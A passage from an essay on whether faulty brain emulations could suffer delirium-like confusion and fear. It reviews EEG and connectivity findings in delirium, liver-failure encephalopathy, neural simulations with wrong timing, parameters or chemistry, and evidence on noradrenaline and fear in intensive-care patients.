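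Measuring functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between activity in different regions, tests Sanders's idea more directly. *Delirium is associated with frequency band specific dysconnectivity in intrinsic connectivity networks* reports a marked loss of alpha-band connectivity across the whole scalp, greatest between the central and frontal electrodes. The study compared 129 delirious patients with 414 controls, according to *Investigating how electroencephalogram measures associate with delirium* (2021), a review of 31 studies by Boord, Moezzi and colleagues. The controls were selected for their normal EEGs, which probably exaggerated the difference. Theta-band connectivity was higher in the delirious patients, so their brain regions had not simply become isolated from one another.

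Brain scans after surgery show a similar pattern. According to *Recent advances in postoperative delirium in elderly patients*, connections in delirious patients weaken within the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when a person is not doing a task. The salience network, which helps to pick out what deserves attention, becomes overactive, and the patient has trouble filtering information. It is hard to describe too little activity in one place and too much in another with the single number *C*₀ − Δ.

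Children are a more serious exception. Boord and colleagues found that children with delirium had overexcitable EEGs and increased connectivity, the reverse of the pattern in older adults. The evidence is thin, because the connectivity result comes from twelve children waking from anaesthesia, of whom five became delirious. Delirium on waking may also be a different condition from the kind that begins days after an operation. If the finding holds up, though, what doctors call delirium can occur with either too much communication in the brain or too little.

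### Scans taken before surgery

In the preprint *Preoperative Cholinergic Signatures Drive Segregated Brain Architecture in Postoperative Delirium* (2025), Taylor, Munn, senior author Sanders and colleagues looked for signs of vulnerability to delirium before it developed. They analysed brain scans of 120 people over 65 who were about to have surgery. None was delirious when scanned, but about a third later became delirious.

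The researchers calculated each brain region's participation coefficient, which measures how evenly its connections are spread across the brain's networks:

*P* = 1 − Σₛ (*k*ₛ / *k*)²

Here *k* is the total strength of the region's connections and *k*ₛ is the part that goes to network *s*. A region that connects only to its own network scores 0, and one that divides its connections equally between two networks scores 0.5. The average was 0.39 in the patients who later became delirious and 0.41 in the others, so the networks were slightly more separate in the patients who became delirious.

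The difference is small, but it is in the direction that Sanders's theory predicts. In a brain with only two networks, a region with about 71% of its connections in one network would score 0.41, and a region with about 73% would score 0.39. The two groups overlapped too much for anyone to predict from the coefficient whether an individual patient would develop delirium. The risk was highest in patients who had both a low coefficient before surgery and a large increase in slow waves afterwards, which fits the idea of a weak starting point combined with a large loss.

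More surprisingly, Taylor and colleagues found stronger connectivity than usual between the nucleus basalis, the main source of acetylcholine for the cortex, and regions towards the back and side of the brain. If delirium comes from a deficit of acetylcholine, people at risk might be expected to have an underactive acetylcholine system. Bursts of activity in the nucleus basalis were followed by greater separation between networks, especially in the patients who later became delirious. The locus coeruleus, which supplies noradrenaline, had weaker connections than usual to the front of the brain.

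Taylor and colleagues speculate that the acetylcholine system was working harder to compensate for damage elsewhere. A system already near its limit could fail under the stress of an operation, so its activity could be too high before surgery and too low during delirium. The study cannot confirm this, because nobody was scanned while delirious. Blood flow scans also do not measure acetylcholine itself, and some connections from the nucleus basalis were weaker than usual.

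The finding makes it harder to say which chemical errors would be dangerous in an emulation. If Taylor and colleagues are right, the balance between acetylcholine and noradrenaline matters more than the level of either. Setting the effect of acetylcholine on the high side may therefore not be safe, although it could guard against delirium if the simple deficit account were correct.

### Liver failure, grade by grade

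Hepatic encephalopathy, the brain dysfunction caused by liver disease, shows how a single cause can take someone from slight inattention to coma. The liver normally removes ammonia, which bacteria and cells in the gut produce. In advanced liver disease, blood bypasses the liver and carries ammonia to the brain. *Clinical Manifestations of Portal Hypertension* describes how astrocytes, the cells that support neurons, convert the ammonia into glutamine, which draws in water and makes the astrocytes swell. Ammonia also damages their mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. Steroids made in the brain strengthen the effect of GABA, its main inhibitory chemical, and acetylcholine levels fall. Inflammation adds to the damage.

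Doctors grade the result on the West Haven scale. The table combines the slightly different criteria in *Hepatic Encephalopathy* and *The Management of Hepatic Encephalopathy from Ward to Domiciliary Care*.

| Grade | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 1 | slight lack of awareness, short attention span, euphoria or anxiety, mistakes in addition |
| 2 | lethargy or apathy, some disorientation, change of personality, inappropriate behaviour, mistakes in subtraction |
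| 3 | confusion, disorientation in time and place, drowsiness or near-stupor, but still responds to speech |
| 4 | coma |

Grades 2 and 3 correspond roughly to delirium, while grade 1 is closer to subsyndromal delirium. The EEG also slows. *Electroencephalography in delirium assessment* lists a study of 108 people with liver disease, in which the 18 who were delirious had a significantly slower rhythm at the back of the head.

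Blood ammonia is a poor guide to a patient's grade. *Myoclonic Disorders* notes that the level is normal in 10 to 20% of patients and tracks severity only in acute cases. Ammonia is only one of several contributing causes, and people differ in how much disturbance they can tolerate. Similarly, the operators of an emulation might know exactly how wrong a parameter was and still be unable to tell from that alone whether the emulation was inattentive, delirious or comatose.

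### How wide is the confused range?

In patients, the range between normal function and coma is wide by some measures. In the 1945 experiments, a drop in EEG frequency of about one wave per second went with light-headedness and slight uneasiness, and Engel and Romano found coma at 1 to 3 waves per second. For someone whose EEG normally runs at 10 waves per second, most of that range is therefore some degree of confusion or stupor.

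The brain can also withstand large changes in its supplies. The insulin subjects' blood sugar fell to between 35 and 49 milligrams per 100 millilitres, about half what most of the chamber subjects had at ground level. They felt weak and anxious but stayed conscious. This suggests that a person can have a substantial fault and still be able to worry about it.

However, the body compensates for many disturbances, so halving the brain's supply from outside need not halve what reaches the neurons. In an emulation without such compensation, halving every synaptic strength might silence it at once. The range of severity that causes confusion is therefore probably narrower in emulations than in patients.

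The speed of the disturbance also matters. Liver failure often develops slowly enough for a patient to pass through every grade. A severe blow to the head can cause coma instantly, and Engel and Romano note that the patient may then pass through the stages in reverse during recovery. They also observed that people who stay unconscious for more than 30 to 60 seconds after fainting usually become delirious before they recover.

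A programming error is present at full strength from the start of a run, so a serious one would be more like the blow to the head. The emulation might be unconscious immediately, without first passing through confusion. Confusion would come later, if developers corrected the error gradually. This gives some support to step 3 of the argument, which depends on such an intermediate stage. It also suggests that repairs may be riskier for the emulation than the original failure.

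The boundary between confusion and coma is partly a matter of convention. *The DSM-5 criteria, level of arousal and delirium diagnosis* (2014) distinguishes arousal, the level of consciousness, from attention, which concerns its content. The two form a hierarchy, because nobody can test the attention of a patient who is barely awake. The article favours an inclusive diagnosis that would count drowsy patients who are not in a coma as delirious. This makes medical sense because reduced arousal is also dangerous, but it means that the least alert patients diagnosed with delirium would include people whose thoughts no one has been able to examine.

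A single scale from clear-headed to comatose may also be too simple. *Delirium in Elderly Patients* reports that the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers distinguished reduced consciousness, which lies between full consciousness and none, from clouded consciousness, in which experience breaks into fragments and hallucinations appear. Someone could be only slightly drowsy but badly clouded, or very drowsy with little clouding. If Jaspers was right, a fault in an emulation could cloud its consciousness without reducing it.

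### Does distress rise or fall with severity?

The West Haven criteria suggest that distress falls as hepatic encephalopathy worsens. Anxiety appears in grade 1, along with euphoria, and gives way to lethargy or apathy in grade 2. *Movement Disorders and Liver Disease* also lists anxiety among the early symptoms and apathy among the later ones. Patients in a coma presumably feel no distress.

But the criteria describe only what doctors can see. A patient in grade 3 may be too drowsy to look anxious, and the interviews with people who had quiet delirium give us reason not to assume such patients feel calm. Liver failure may also be unusual because it strengthens the brain's inhibitory signals, which might sedate patients in a way other causes would not.

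Engel and Romano thought that the severity of a delirium had little to do with how a patient behaved. The slowing of the EEG matched the loss of awareness but not "the more personal aspects of behavior". Some patients hid a considerable delirium behind jokes and good manners, and some with healthy personalities slipped silently into coma. Others panicked, and a few injured themselves trying to escape. Engel and Romano explained the difference by the strength of each patient's ego, a psychoanalytic idea that is hard to test, but their observation does not depend on that explanation. In the 1945 experiment, K's EEG slowed about as much on alcohol as on insulin, yet he enjoyed only one of the two, which supports the observation, at least for mild impairment.

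The severity of the disturbance probably still limits what a patient can fear. To be afraid that the nurses are murderers, a patient has to recognise nurses, understand murder and keep the idea in mind. Someone who is nearly comatose may be unable to do any of this, although simpler feelings such as pain or breathlessness could remain. Someone with very mild delirium can check a frightening thought and dismiss it. Elaborate terror is therefore most likely at intermediate severity, when patients can still imagine a threat but can no longer recognise that it isn't real. This is a guess, because no study described here tracked patients' fear across grades of severity.

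If the guess is right, the danger for an emulation would arise at a level of function well above the one at which it first showed signs of life. Developers who slowly repaired a silent emulation would first take it through something like stupor, when it might feel very little. It would become capable of detailed fears only later, as its performance improved and the developers had more reason to keep it running.

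## What wrong timing, parameters and chemistry do to simulated brains

The argument for frightened confusion depends on faults that disturb an emulation without silencing it. We cannot learn from patients how common such faults would be in software, because patients' bodies compensate for many disturbances and nobody can delay every signal in a patient's brain by a third. Modellers can do this to a simulated brain, but most of the simulations they have studied are far simpler than an emulation. Some contain only three neurons, and others represent millions of neurons with a single number.

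### Slow time and wrong timing

If a computer stretches every delay and response time in an emulation by the same factor, the emulation runs more slowly, but its events keep the same order and relative timing. At half speed, a thought that took the original person one minute would take the emulation two, and it could not notice the difference if its virtual surroundings slowed down equally. A functionalist would expect it to have the same experiences, spread over more of our time.

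An emulation that runs slowly has trouble only when it interacts with something that has not slowed down. To an emulation running at half speed, a visitor who speaks 150 words a minute would seem to speak 300. A virtual body running at normal speed might fall over before the emulated brain could correct its balance. Operators could fix both problems by slowing the voice and the body to match.

The effect is different if delays and response times are wrong by different factors. The equation below illustrates this with a single loop that suppresses its own activity after a delay, though it is not a model of a brain.

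τ · *x*′(*t*) = −*x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *x* is the activity above or below its resting level, and τ sets how quickly it returns to rest. The loop also pushes against whatever *x* was *d* milliseconds ago, with a strength, or gain, of *g*. If the gain is low, any disturbance dies away. If it is high, the push arrives after *x* has already swung the other way and drives it further out, so each swing is larger than the last. In between is a critical gain at which *x* oscillates steadily. Substituting a steady wave, *x* = cos(ω*t*), into the equation gives two conditions:

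1 + *g* · cos(ω*d*) = 0 and ωτ = *g* · sin(ω*d*)

The delay *d* and the time constant τ set the rhythm's angular frequency ω through tan(ω*d*) = −ωτ, and the critical gain through *g* = √(1 + ω²τ²). Dividing ω by 2π gives the frequency in hertz. The table shows both values for several settings.

| Response time τ | Delay *d* | Rhythm at onset | Critical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 41 ms | 10.0 Hz | 1.18 |
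| 10 ms | 55 ms | 7.8 Hz | 1.11 |
| 10 ms | 82 ms | 5.5 Hz | 1.06 |
| 20 ms | 41 ms | 8.9 Hz | 1.50 |
| 20 ms | 82 ms | 5.0 Hz | 1.18 |

Raising the delay from 41 to 55 milliseconds slows the rhythm from the middle of the alpha range to just below it. It also makes the loop less stable. With a gain of 1.15, a disturbance dies away if the delay is 41 milliseconds but grows if it is 55. Doubling the response time alone makes the loop more stable, raising the critical gain to 1.50. Wrong timing can therefore excite or quieten a circuit, depending on which times are wrong.

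If both times double, the rhythm halves to 5.0 Hz and the critical gain stays the same, because the loop is running at half speed. Doubling only the delay gives a similar rhythm of 5.5 Hz but changes more than the loop's speed. An operator who saw an emulation's alpha rhythm slow to about 5 Hz would have to check how fast the program was running before concluding that anything was wrong with it.

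Real alpha rhythms may not come from a delayed loop. Hindriks and van Putten (2013) list signals reverberating between the thalamus and the cortex as one of several explanations. In the others, the rhythm comes from properties of particular neurons, or from networks within the thalamus or the cortex alone.

### How the times could come apart

A developer could make every delay wrong by getting a single number wrong. In the whole-brain models that Glomb, Cabral and colleagues (2020) review in *Computational models in Electroencephalography*, the delay between two regions depends on the distance between them and the speed at which signals travel. A wrong speed changes every long-distance delay without changing the neurons' response times.

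Suppose two brain regions are 12 centimetres apart and signals travel between them at 6 metres per second, so each signal takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. If the modeller enters 4 metres per second instead, the simulated signals take 30 milliseconds. The extra 10 milliseconds are a tenth of a cycle for a 10 Hz rhythm, so the two regions might stay roughly in step. For a 40 Hz rhythm, the same lag is four-tenths of a cycle, and the peaks from one region would arrive close to the other's troughs. The error could disrupt fast communication across the brain while leaving the slower rhythms looking nearly normal.

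An overlong time step also affects fast processes most. In the simplest method of solving the equations, each step of length *h* multiplies a decaying voltage by 1 − *h*/τ, where τ is the cell's response time. *Alpha rhythm slowing in a modified thalamo-cortico-thalamic model related with Alzheimer's disease* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020) uses a response time of 50 milliseconds for slow inhibitory cells and 3 milliseconds for fast ones. With a step of 4 milliseconds, the slow cells' voltage would fall to 92% of its value at each step, which is almost exactly right. The fast cells' voltage should fall to 26% but would become −33%, so it would change sign at each step. With a step of more than 6 milliseconds, it would also grow without limit.

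Living brains can also have mismatched timing when they are cooled, because cooling slows some processes more than others. *Differential temperature sensitivity of synaptic and firing processes* uses a model to argue that temperature affects synapses and firing to different degrees, and that this explains why cooling has such varied effects on epileptic discharges in experiments. A cold brain may therefore be a better biological comparison for a mistimed emulation than an infected brain is.

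This shows that timing errors can produce slow rhythms and instability without any change in wiring or chemistry, but not that a mistimed emulation would be confused.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-known test of how precisely a circuit's parameters need to be set used a model of a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The neurons produce a repeating three-part rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced the group to three model cells. They simulated 20.25 million versions of the circuit, one for every combination of 150 selections of cells and 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths.

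In about 20% of the simulated circuits, the cells fired in the right order. Only about 2% also matched recordings from real animals in features such as the length of the cycle and the duration of each cell's burst. Some of these circuits had very different synapses but almost indistinguishable activity.

The earlier example with 20 independent settings assumed that each of an emulation's settings has to be roughly right, and this result gives some reason to doubt that. A synapse that is much too strong can be harmless if other parts of the circuit offset it. This also makes errors harder to predict, because whether a particular strength is safe depends on the rest of the circuit.

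Partial function also seems common. About 18% of the versions had the right order but failed the stricter tests, so partly working circuits outnumbered fully working ones by about eight to one. Nearly 80% did not even get the order right. However, Prinz and colleagues spread their settings over a wide range instead of starting from a good circuit and making small mistakes, so these percentages are not the odds for an emulation. A stomach rhythm with the wrong burst length is also very different from a confused mind.

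The fly models provide a test on a much larger network. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a brain model that several later groups used. The model gives every neuron the same threshold and response time, and its one free parameter is the strength of a single synapse. Real fly neurons differ in all these respects, so most of the model's values must be wrong for most of its cells. Even so, about nine in ten of the predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check against experiments were correct. Most of these predictions concerned which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, or which ones the fly needs in order to feed or groom.

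This is good evidence that simple responses can survive errors in every neuron if the wiring is right. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on precise timing or on activity that outlasts the stimulus. The overall strength also matters a great deal. A developer who used Muñoz Arias's constant for the female fly in the male's model would exceed the male's limit by about 53%, even though both flies are the same species and each value works in its own model.

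### Gradual decline and sudden change

To study brain rhythms, modellers often use neural mass models, which treat a whole population of similar neurons as one unit. Li, Yang and Sun's model has seven such populations, three in the thalamus and four in the cortex. Each one converts its average voltage *V* into an average firing rate:

firing rate = 5 / (1 + e^(0.56 · (6 − *V*)))

The rate is in spikes per second and *V* is in millivolts. At the threshold of 6 millivolts, a population fires at half its maximum rate, or 2.5 spikes per second. If a programming error raised the threshold to 8 millivolts, the same voltage would produce 1.2 spikes per second. The curve is smooth, so a slightly smaller error would have a slightly smaller effect on a single population.

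Populations that are connected in loops can still change suddenly. Li and colleagues weakened connections one at a time to imitate the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease. Weakening any of four connections, two excitatory and two inhibitory, reduced the peak strength of the alpha rhythm in the thalamus. It could also move the thalamus from a limit cycle, in which activity repeats, to a point attractor, in which activity settles at a fixed level. Li and colleagues describe the result as slowing, but they measured a drop in the alpha rhythm's strength, not its frequency.

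In *Effects of Cholinergic Neuromodulation on Thalamocortical Rhythms During NREM Sleep*, Li, Song and colleagues (2020) gradually raised the leak of potassium out of thalamic cells in a sleep model. At the lowest setting, the cells fired little and did not oscillate. As the leak increased, they produced spindles (bursts of waves typical of light sleep), then fast oscillations and then slow ones. The settings used to illustrate the fast and slow oscillations differed by only about 16%.

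If the potassium leak of such a network were corrected in small steps, the network would move between distinct kinds of activity rather than improve steadily. One of the intermediate kinds might support confused experience, but it could equally resemble dreamless sleep. In that case, an emulation could pass from silence to normal function through states that partly worked in an engineering sense but involved no experience.

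Stefanovski, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Scales in Alzheimer's Disease*, point out that small disturbances can have enormous effects in a non-linear system such as the brain. Bond, Durrant and colleagues (2014), in *Studying the effects of thalamic interneurons in a thalamocortical neural mass model*, found one model to be highly sensitive to the rates of the reactions that carry signals across synapses. The stomach circuit and the fly show that large errors can also have small effects. Both can be true because a network may tolerate a large change in one direction and collapse after a much smaller one in another.

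Developers could make an emulation more tolerant of errors by adding a rule that strengthens inhibition wherever activity rises. Living brains have similar mechanisms, and some whole-brain models now include them to prevent runaway firing. Such a rule would make some fatal errors survivable, which might increase the share of faulty runs that end in confusion. It could also hide an error without removing it, as tuning by hand can.

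On balance, these simulations support step 3 of the argument, that some errors fall between harmless and fatal. Partly working states occur in nearly every model tested this way. The simulations don't give a reliable estimate of how often an emulation would end up in such a state, or of how many of these states would resemble delirium.

### Less acetylcholine, slower rhythm

The clearest simulation of a chemical error comes from research on Alzheimer's disease, in which the brain loses many of the neurons that release acetylcholine. In *Effect of acetylcholine deficiency on neural oscillation in a brainstem-thalamus-cortex neurocomputational model*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) simulated connected populations of neurons in these three regions and imitated a shortage of acetylcholine by weakening the links that depend on it. In the main test, they weakened only the link from the brainstem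 to the cells that relay signals through the thalamus, and measured the dominant rhythm of those cells.

| Strength of the link | Dominant rhythm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.25 Hz |
| 82 | 8.5 Hz |
| 70 | 7 Hz |
| 60 | about 6 Hz |

The rhythm slowed steadily, crossing from the alpha to the theta range at a strength of about 80. That boundary is a convention, and the model's behavior did not change abruptly there. Theta activity also became stronger, alpha activity weaker and the waves smaller. Weakening the link by 30% lowered the rhythm's frequency by slightly more than the difference between the unimpaired and the delirious patients in Thomas and colleagues' EEG study.

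This model represents acetylcholine only as the strength of certain connections, so a chemical error and a parameter error are the same thing. In an emulation without acetylcholine, a chemical shortage couldn't cause slowing, but brainstem connections that were too weak could still cause the equivalent electrically. Leaving neuromodulators out of the minimum requirements is therefore less of a problem for the argument from delirium.

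The figures in the table come from weakening only acetylcholine's excitation of the relay cells. In the model, acetylcholine also inhibits two other groups of thalamic cells, and a real shortage would weaken all these effects together. Yang and colleagues solved their equations in steps of 1/256 of a second, or about 3.9 milliseconds. If their fast inhibitory cells respond as quickly as those of Li, Yang and Sun, these steps are too long to track the cells' responses accurately, although the steady trend in the results probably does not depend on the step size.

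In the sleep model, stronger acetylcholine input to the thalamus and cortex made spindles and slow oscillations last longer, so more acetylcholine does not always mean faster rhythms. This does not contradict the Alzheimer's model, because the sleep model describes a sleeping brain, but it suggests that the effect of a chemical error depends on the brain's current state. A setting that seemed safe while an emulation was awake might cause problems when it slept.

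*A Comparison of Multiscale Permutation Entropy Measures* describes a model of the thalamus and cortex that imitates wakefulness, anaesthesia and recovery as its modulatory inputs change. An emulation with a perfect connectome could therefore fall into a state like anaesthesia for purely chemical reasons, and a single correction might wake it.

### Synapses that recover too slowly

Only a few modellers have tried to reproduce the brain activity of delirious patients. In *A Mean Field Model of Acute Hepatic Encephalopathy*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2018) modelled the brain dysfunction that follows sudden liver failure, which they describe as a common form of delirium. In severe cases, the EEG often contains triphasic waves, which are large and recur at fairly regular intervals.

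Their model has one population of excitatory cells and one of inhibitory cells, and it includes three changes that ammonia and other toxins might cause. Neurons become easier to excite, inhibitory signals last longer, and synapses lack the energy to recover properly after use. The strength of a synapse, Γ, changes as follows:

dΓ/d*t* = (Γ_rest − Γ)/τ_rec − *p* · *S* · Γ

The first term restores the synapse to its resting strength over a recovery time τ_rec. The second weakens it at a rate that depends on the firing rate *S* and a constant *p*. If firing is steady, the synapse settles at Γ_rest / (1 + *p* · *S* · τ_rec). If *p* · *S* · τ_rec equals 1, the synapse settles at half its resting strength. If recovery then took nine times as long at the same firing rate, its strength would fall to a tenth of the resting value.

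In the full model, activity comes in waves. Each wave builds up, exhausts the synapses and collapses, and the next starts once the synapses have recovered. When Song and colleagues made the excitatory synapses recover nine times more slowly, the average interval between waves rose from 0.54 seconds to about 1 second. Making inhibitory signals last longer also lengthened the interval, whereas making the neurons more excitable had little effect on it.

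They then fitted the recovery times to recordings from five patients. The model's intervals did not differ significantly from the patients', but with so few people this is a weak test. The fit also covers only the timing of the waves, not their shape, their spread across the scalp, or the patients' thinking.

Song and colleagues tested their method by generating artificial recordings with known settings and then estimating those settings from the recordings. Their estimate of the excitatory recovery time was within 2% of the true value, but their estimate of the inhibitory one was about 19% too low. Operators who tried to diagnose an emulation from its rhythms might have the same difficulty, even with only two unknown numbers. They could also inspect the settings directly, but that would help only if they knew the right values.

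The model is useful for the comparison with delirium because a programmer could easily make synapses recover too slowly by mistake. An emulation with this error could produce something like the triphasic waves of liver failure, even if it didn't simulate the liver, ammonia or energy supply. It is unknown whether it would also be as confused as the patients, because nothing in the model corresponds to attention or memory.

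### Too little energy

A severe shortage of energy can have a quite different result. In burst suppression, the EEG alternates between bursts of strong activity and periods in which it is almost flat. Doctors see this pattern in coma, under deep anaesthesia and when the brain is very cold. Ching and colleagues (2012), in *A neurophysiological–metabolic model for burst suppression*, proposed one explanation for all of these cases:

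1. Firing uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy.
2. When ATP runs low, certain potassium channels open and make it harder for the neurons to fire.
3. The neurons fall silent and use less energy, so ATP builds up again.
4. The channels close and a new burst begins.

If the brain produces energy more slowly, the silences become longer. Suppose that neurons use 12 units of energy per second while they fire and that the brain supplies 2. Over a full cycle, use has to equal supply, so the neurons can fire for only 2/12, or 17%, of the time. If the supply halves, they can fire for only 8% of it. (These figures are invented and much simpler than the model.)

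An emulation that included metabolism with the energy supply set far too low might behave like this. It would be silent most of the time, and its brief bursts would resemble brain activity in coma more than in delirium. This supports the case for clean failure, at least for large errors of this type. The potassium channels stabilise the network by shutting it down, so they may prevent the prolonged, disorganised activity that confusion seems to require.

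An emulation without metabolism could not fail in this way, because it would have no energy supply to exhaust. The same excessive firing would continue indefinitely. Leaving out metabolism could therefore remove a safeguard, and a more biologically complete emulation might be more likely to fall silent when something went wrong.

Milder energy shortages are harder to match to a particular EEG pattern. Ruijter, Hofmeijer and colleagues (2016), in *A computational model for EEG recovery in postanoxic encephalopathy*, modelled the EEG after a period without oxygen and note that the patterns vary with the severity of the damage and the time since it happened. The effects of energy faults in general probably vary in the same way, so burst suppression would be one end of a range of EEG patterns.

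Modellers have also tested some faults more than others. Zandt, Visser and colleagues (2013) explain in *Modeling pathological brain rhythms* that neural mass models can easily include conditions that affect synapses, such as anaesthesia or a lack of oxygen. It is less obvious how to include conditions that change how readily neurons fire, such as excess potassium in the blood. Faults in the firing threshold may therefore be underrepresented in the evidence, even though they would be easy to introduce into an emulation.

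### A hypothesis about lost connectivity

According to Fan and colleagues, a modelling study proposed that an imbalance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, together with stronger fluctuations in signals from below the cortex, could disrupt functional connectivity and so contribute to delirium.

*Neural Network Modeling of EEG Patterns in Encephalopathy* (2013), by Ponten, Tewarie, Slooter and colleagues, introduces neural mass modelling and the analysis of brain networks, and discusses what they had contributed to the study of neurological disease. It ends by speculating about how combining the two could explain encephalopathy. The paper presents this as a way to gain new insights, so the proposal is best treated as a hypothesis. Arjen Slooter later led the proposal for a common vocabulary of delirium and encephalopathy.

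The hypothesis is still reasonable. Suppose two regions share a signal and each also has its own random fluctuations. If the signal and the fluctuations have equal variance, the correlation between the regions is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the variance of the fluctuations doubles, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, although no connection has changed. An emulation with too much random noise in each region could therefore look disconnected even if its wiring was perfect. But if the extra fluctuations came from a source that both regions shared, the correlation would rise. Noise could raise or lower measured connectivity depending on where it entered, so connectivity alone would be a poor guide to the fault.

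### What the rhythms leave out

These models reproduce brain rhythms or simple behaviour. None can pay attention, lose track of a conversation or mistake a nurse for a murderer, so none can show whether a fault would cause confusion, let alone fear. Yang and colleagues' model has a single cortical module, so it cannot even show a loss of communication between parts of the cortex, which is one of the usual signs of delirium according to *Quantitative Electroencephalogram Changes before and after Postoperative Delirium*.

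A slow rhythm can also have different causes. In the examples above, an alpha rhythm slowed because of a long delay, a weak connection or a program running at half speed. Glomb and colleagues explain that many different combinations of cells and circuits can produce similar EEGs. The activity of neurons therefore can't be uniquely determined from the EEG. The EEG also detects neurons only when large numbers of them are active at nearly the same time, and it may miss much of what matters for a person's thoughts.

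Even the analysis of a simple model can mislead. Sen-Bhattacharya (2013), in *Combined study of time-series bifurcation and power spectral behaviour*, warns that modellers who look only at how much activity occurs at each frequency may draw the wrong conclusions, and recommends also examining how the output changes over time. Li, Yang and Sun's two results are an example. The shift from a limit cycle to a point attractor changes what the network does, but the weaker alpha peak on its own looks like a difference of degree.

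A better test would use a simulated brain trained or built to keep its attention on one object while others competed for it. Researchers could then lengthen its delays, weaken its synapses or alter its chemistry. If very different faults caused the same wandering attention and the same fluctuations, that would be much stronger evidence for a common syndrome than slow rhythms are. A fly model may eventually be able to perform a similar task, since living flies can fix on one object and ignore another.

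Testing whether a wrong delay causes terror would require a more capable simulation, one that could feel terror. This raises an ethical problem, because researchers who deliberately mistimed a human emulation to find out might terrify it.

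## Where the fear in delirium comes from

Fear in delirium matters for emulations only if it comes from something an emulation would share with a patient. The fear has three main explanations. Illness may change the brain's arousal chemistry, mainly by causing it to release too much noradrenaline, so that the patient feels alarmed whatever is happening. The brain may also go on detecting threats as usual but lose the ability to check whether they are real. Or the patient may simply be in a frightening place, unable to speak, with a tube in the throat and strangers doing painful things.

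A faulty emulation could easily lose the ability to check its alarms. It could have too much noradrenaline only if its builders had included noradrenaline or something that does the same job. Its operators would choose its surroundings.

### Too much noradrenaline

The brain's main source of noradrenaline is the locus coeruleus, a pair of tiny cell clusters in the brainstem. According to *New approaches for the quantification and targeting of noradrenergic dysfunction*, these cells connect to much of the brain, including the amygdala, which helps detect threats, and the front of the cortex. If they became overactive, a patient might feel alarmed for no particular reason. In *A Critical Reappraisal of Haloperidol for Delirium Management*, Jiang and Gunther (2025) link anxiety to excess noradrenaline, which they say occurs in alcohol withdrawal. They say noradrenaline falls below normal in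 hepatic encephalopathy, which fits the apathy of its later grades.

*Cerebrospinal fluid catecholamines in delirium and dementia* notes that researchers believe noradrenaline and dopamine are overactive in delirium but have little biochemical evidence for it. In *The Locus Coeruleus Noradrenaline System in Delirium*, Hansen and Rediske (2021) propose that noradrenaline rises in hyperactive delirium and falls in hypoactive delirium. If they are right, and if noradrenaline is the main cause of fear, quiet patients should be much less afraid than agitated ones. The cancer study found weak evidence that both groups were equally distressed, which counts against this prediction, although distress is not always fear.

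### What the dexmedetomidine trials show

Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that acts on the receptors through which the locus coeruleus limits its own noradrenaline output. *The Sedative Effect of Propranolol on Critically Ill Patients* describes the drug as almost completely inhibiting the locus coeruleus. If noradrenaline causes the fear in delirium, dexmedetomidine should relieve it.

Most trials have instead measured whether the drug prevents delirium, and their results conflict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dexmedetomidine for postoperative delirium in surgical patients*, review several of them:

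| Patients | Delirium with the drug | Delirium without it |
|---|---|---|
| 700 older people, non-cardiac surgery | 9% | 23% |
| Older people, major non-cardiac surgery | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| 794 people, cardiac surgery | 17% | 12% |
| Cardiac surgery, drug given overnight | 12.6% | 12.4% |

Differences in dose and timing may explain some of the conflict. The results are more favorable when the drug is compared with propofol, another sedative. *Dexmedetomidine vs. propofol for sedation in mechanically ventilated ICU patients* combined 15 trials with 1,603 patients and found that the odds of delirium were about half as high on dexmedetomidine as on propofol.

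Even a drug that prevented every case of delirium would not show where the fear comes from, because people who never become delirious never have that fear, whatever would have caused it. Dexmedetomidine also reduces inflammation and preserves deep sleep, so its success in some trials may have little to do with noradrenaline.

Trials that measured anxiety are more relevant. *The anxiolytic effect of dexmedetomidine in adult perioperative patients* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 trials with 1,373 surgical patients. Anxiety was on average 0.73 standard deviations lower with the drug, but results varied so much between trials that the effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from 2.97 standard deviations lower to 1.50 higher. The drug showed no clear benefit when compared with other active drugs rather than saline. The trials did not select patients for delirium, so they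 mostly measured the ordinary worries of surgical patients.

One very small trial measured both delirium and anxiety in patients on ventilators. According to *Dexmedetomidine’s Role in Adult ICU After 20 Years of Experience*, the 11 patients on dexmedetomidine had less delirium than the 12 on midazolam, but similar rates of anxiety. Midazolam relieves anxiety, so the similar rates are not good evidence against the noradrenaline explanation.

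Other studies measured agitation. *A target trial emulation of dexmedetomidine to treat agitation*, an analysis of hospital records, found that agitation resolved in 94% of the patients who received the drug and 72% of those who did not. This doesn't show that the drug reduced fear, because a sedated patient may stop pulling at tubes and still be afraid.

Jiang and Gunther report that in one trial, the dopamine blocker haloperidol reduced agitation and later intrusive memories but did not shorten the delirium or reduce post-traumatic stress disorder. This suggests that a drug can make delirium less upsetting without shortening it, and that noradrenaline is not the only chemical involved.

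A better test would be to give dexmedetomidine to people who are already delirious, then measure their fear and attention separately. If they became less afraid but stayed just as confused, that would be good evidence for the noradrenaline explanation.

### A necklace that was too tight

Darbyshire, Greig and colleagues (2016), in *I Can Remember Sort of Vivid People…but to Me They Were Plasticine*, reanalysed interviews with 40 people who had been in intensive care in the UK. One woman thought her breathing tube was a necklace that was too tight, and could not understand why the nurse let her sleep in it. A man mistook a get-well balloon floating in the dark for a bogeyman. Another thought he was a washing machine in a shop and that people came by now and then to adjust him, which may have been staff changing the settings on his ventilator.

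In these cases, the patient noticed something real and explained it wrongly. Most people have never been a patient in intensive care, and many of these patients did not realise they were in hospital, so they looked for explanations in what they knew. Many believed they were on a ship, train, plane or spaceship. Darbyshire and colleagues suggest that this is because people associate constant noise, light and activity with airports and stations. The Barcelona doctor's futuristic airports may have had the same origin.

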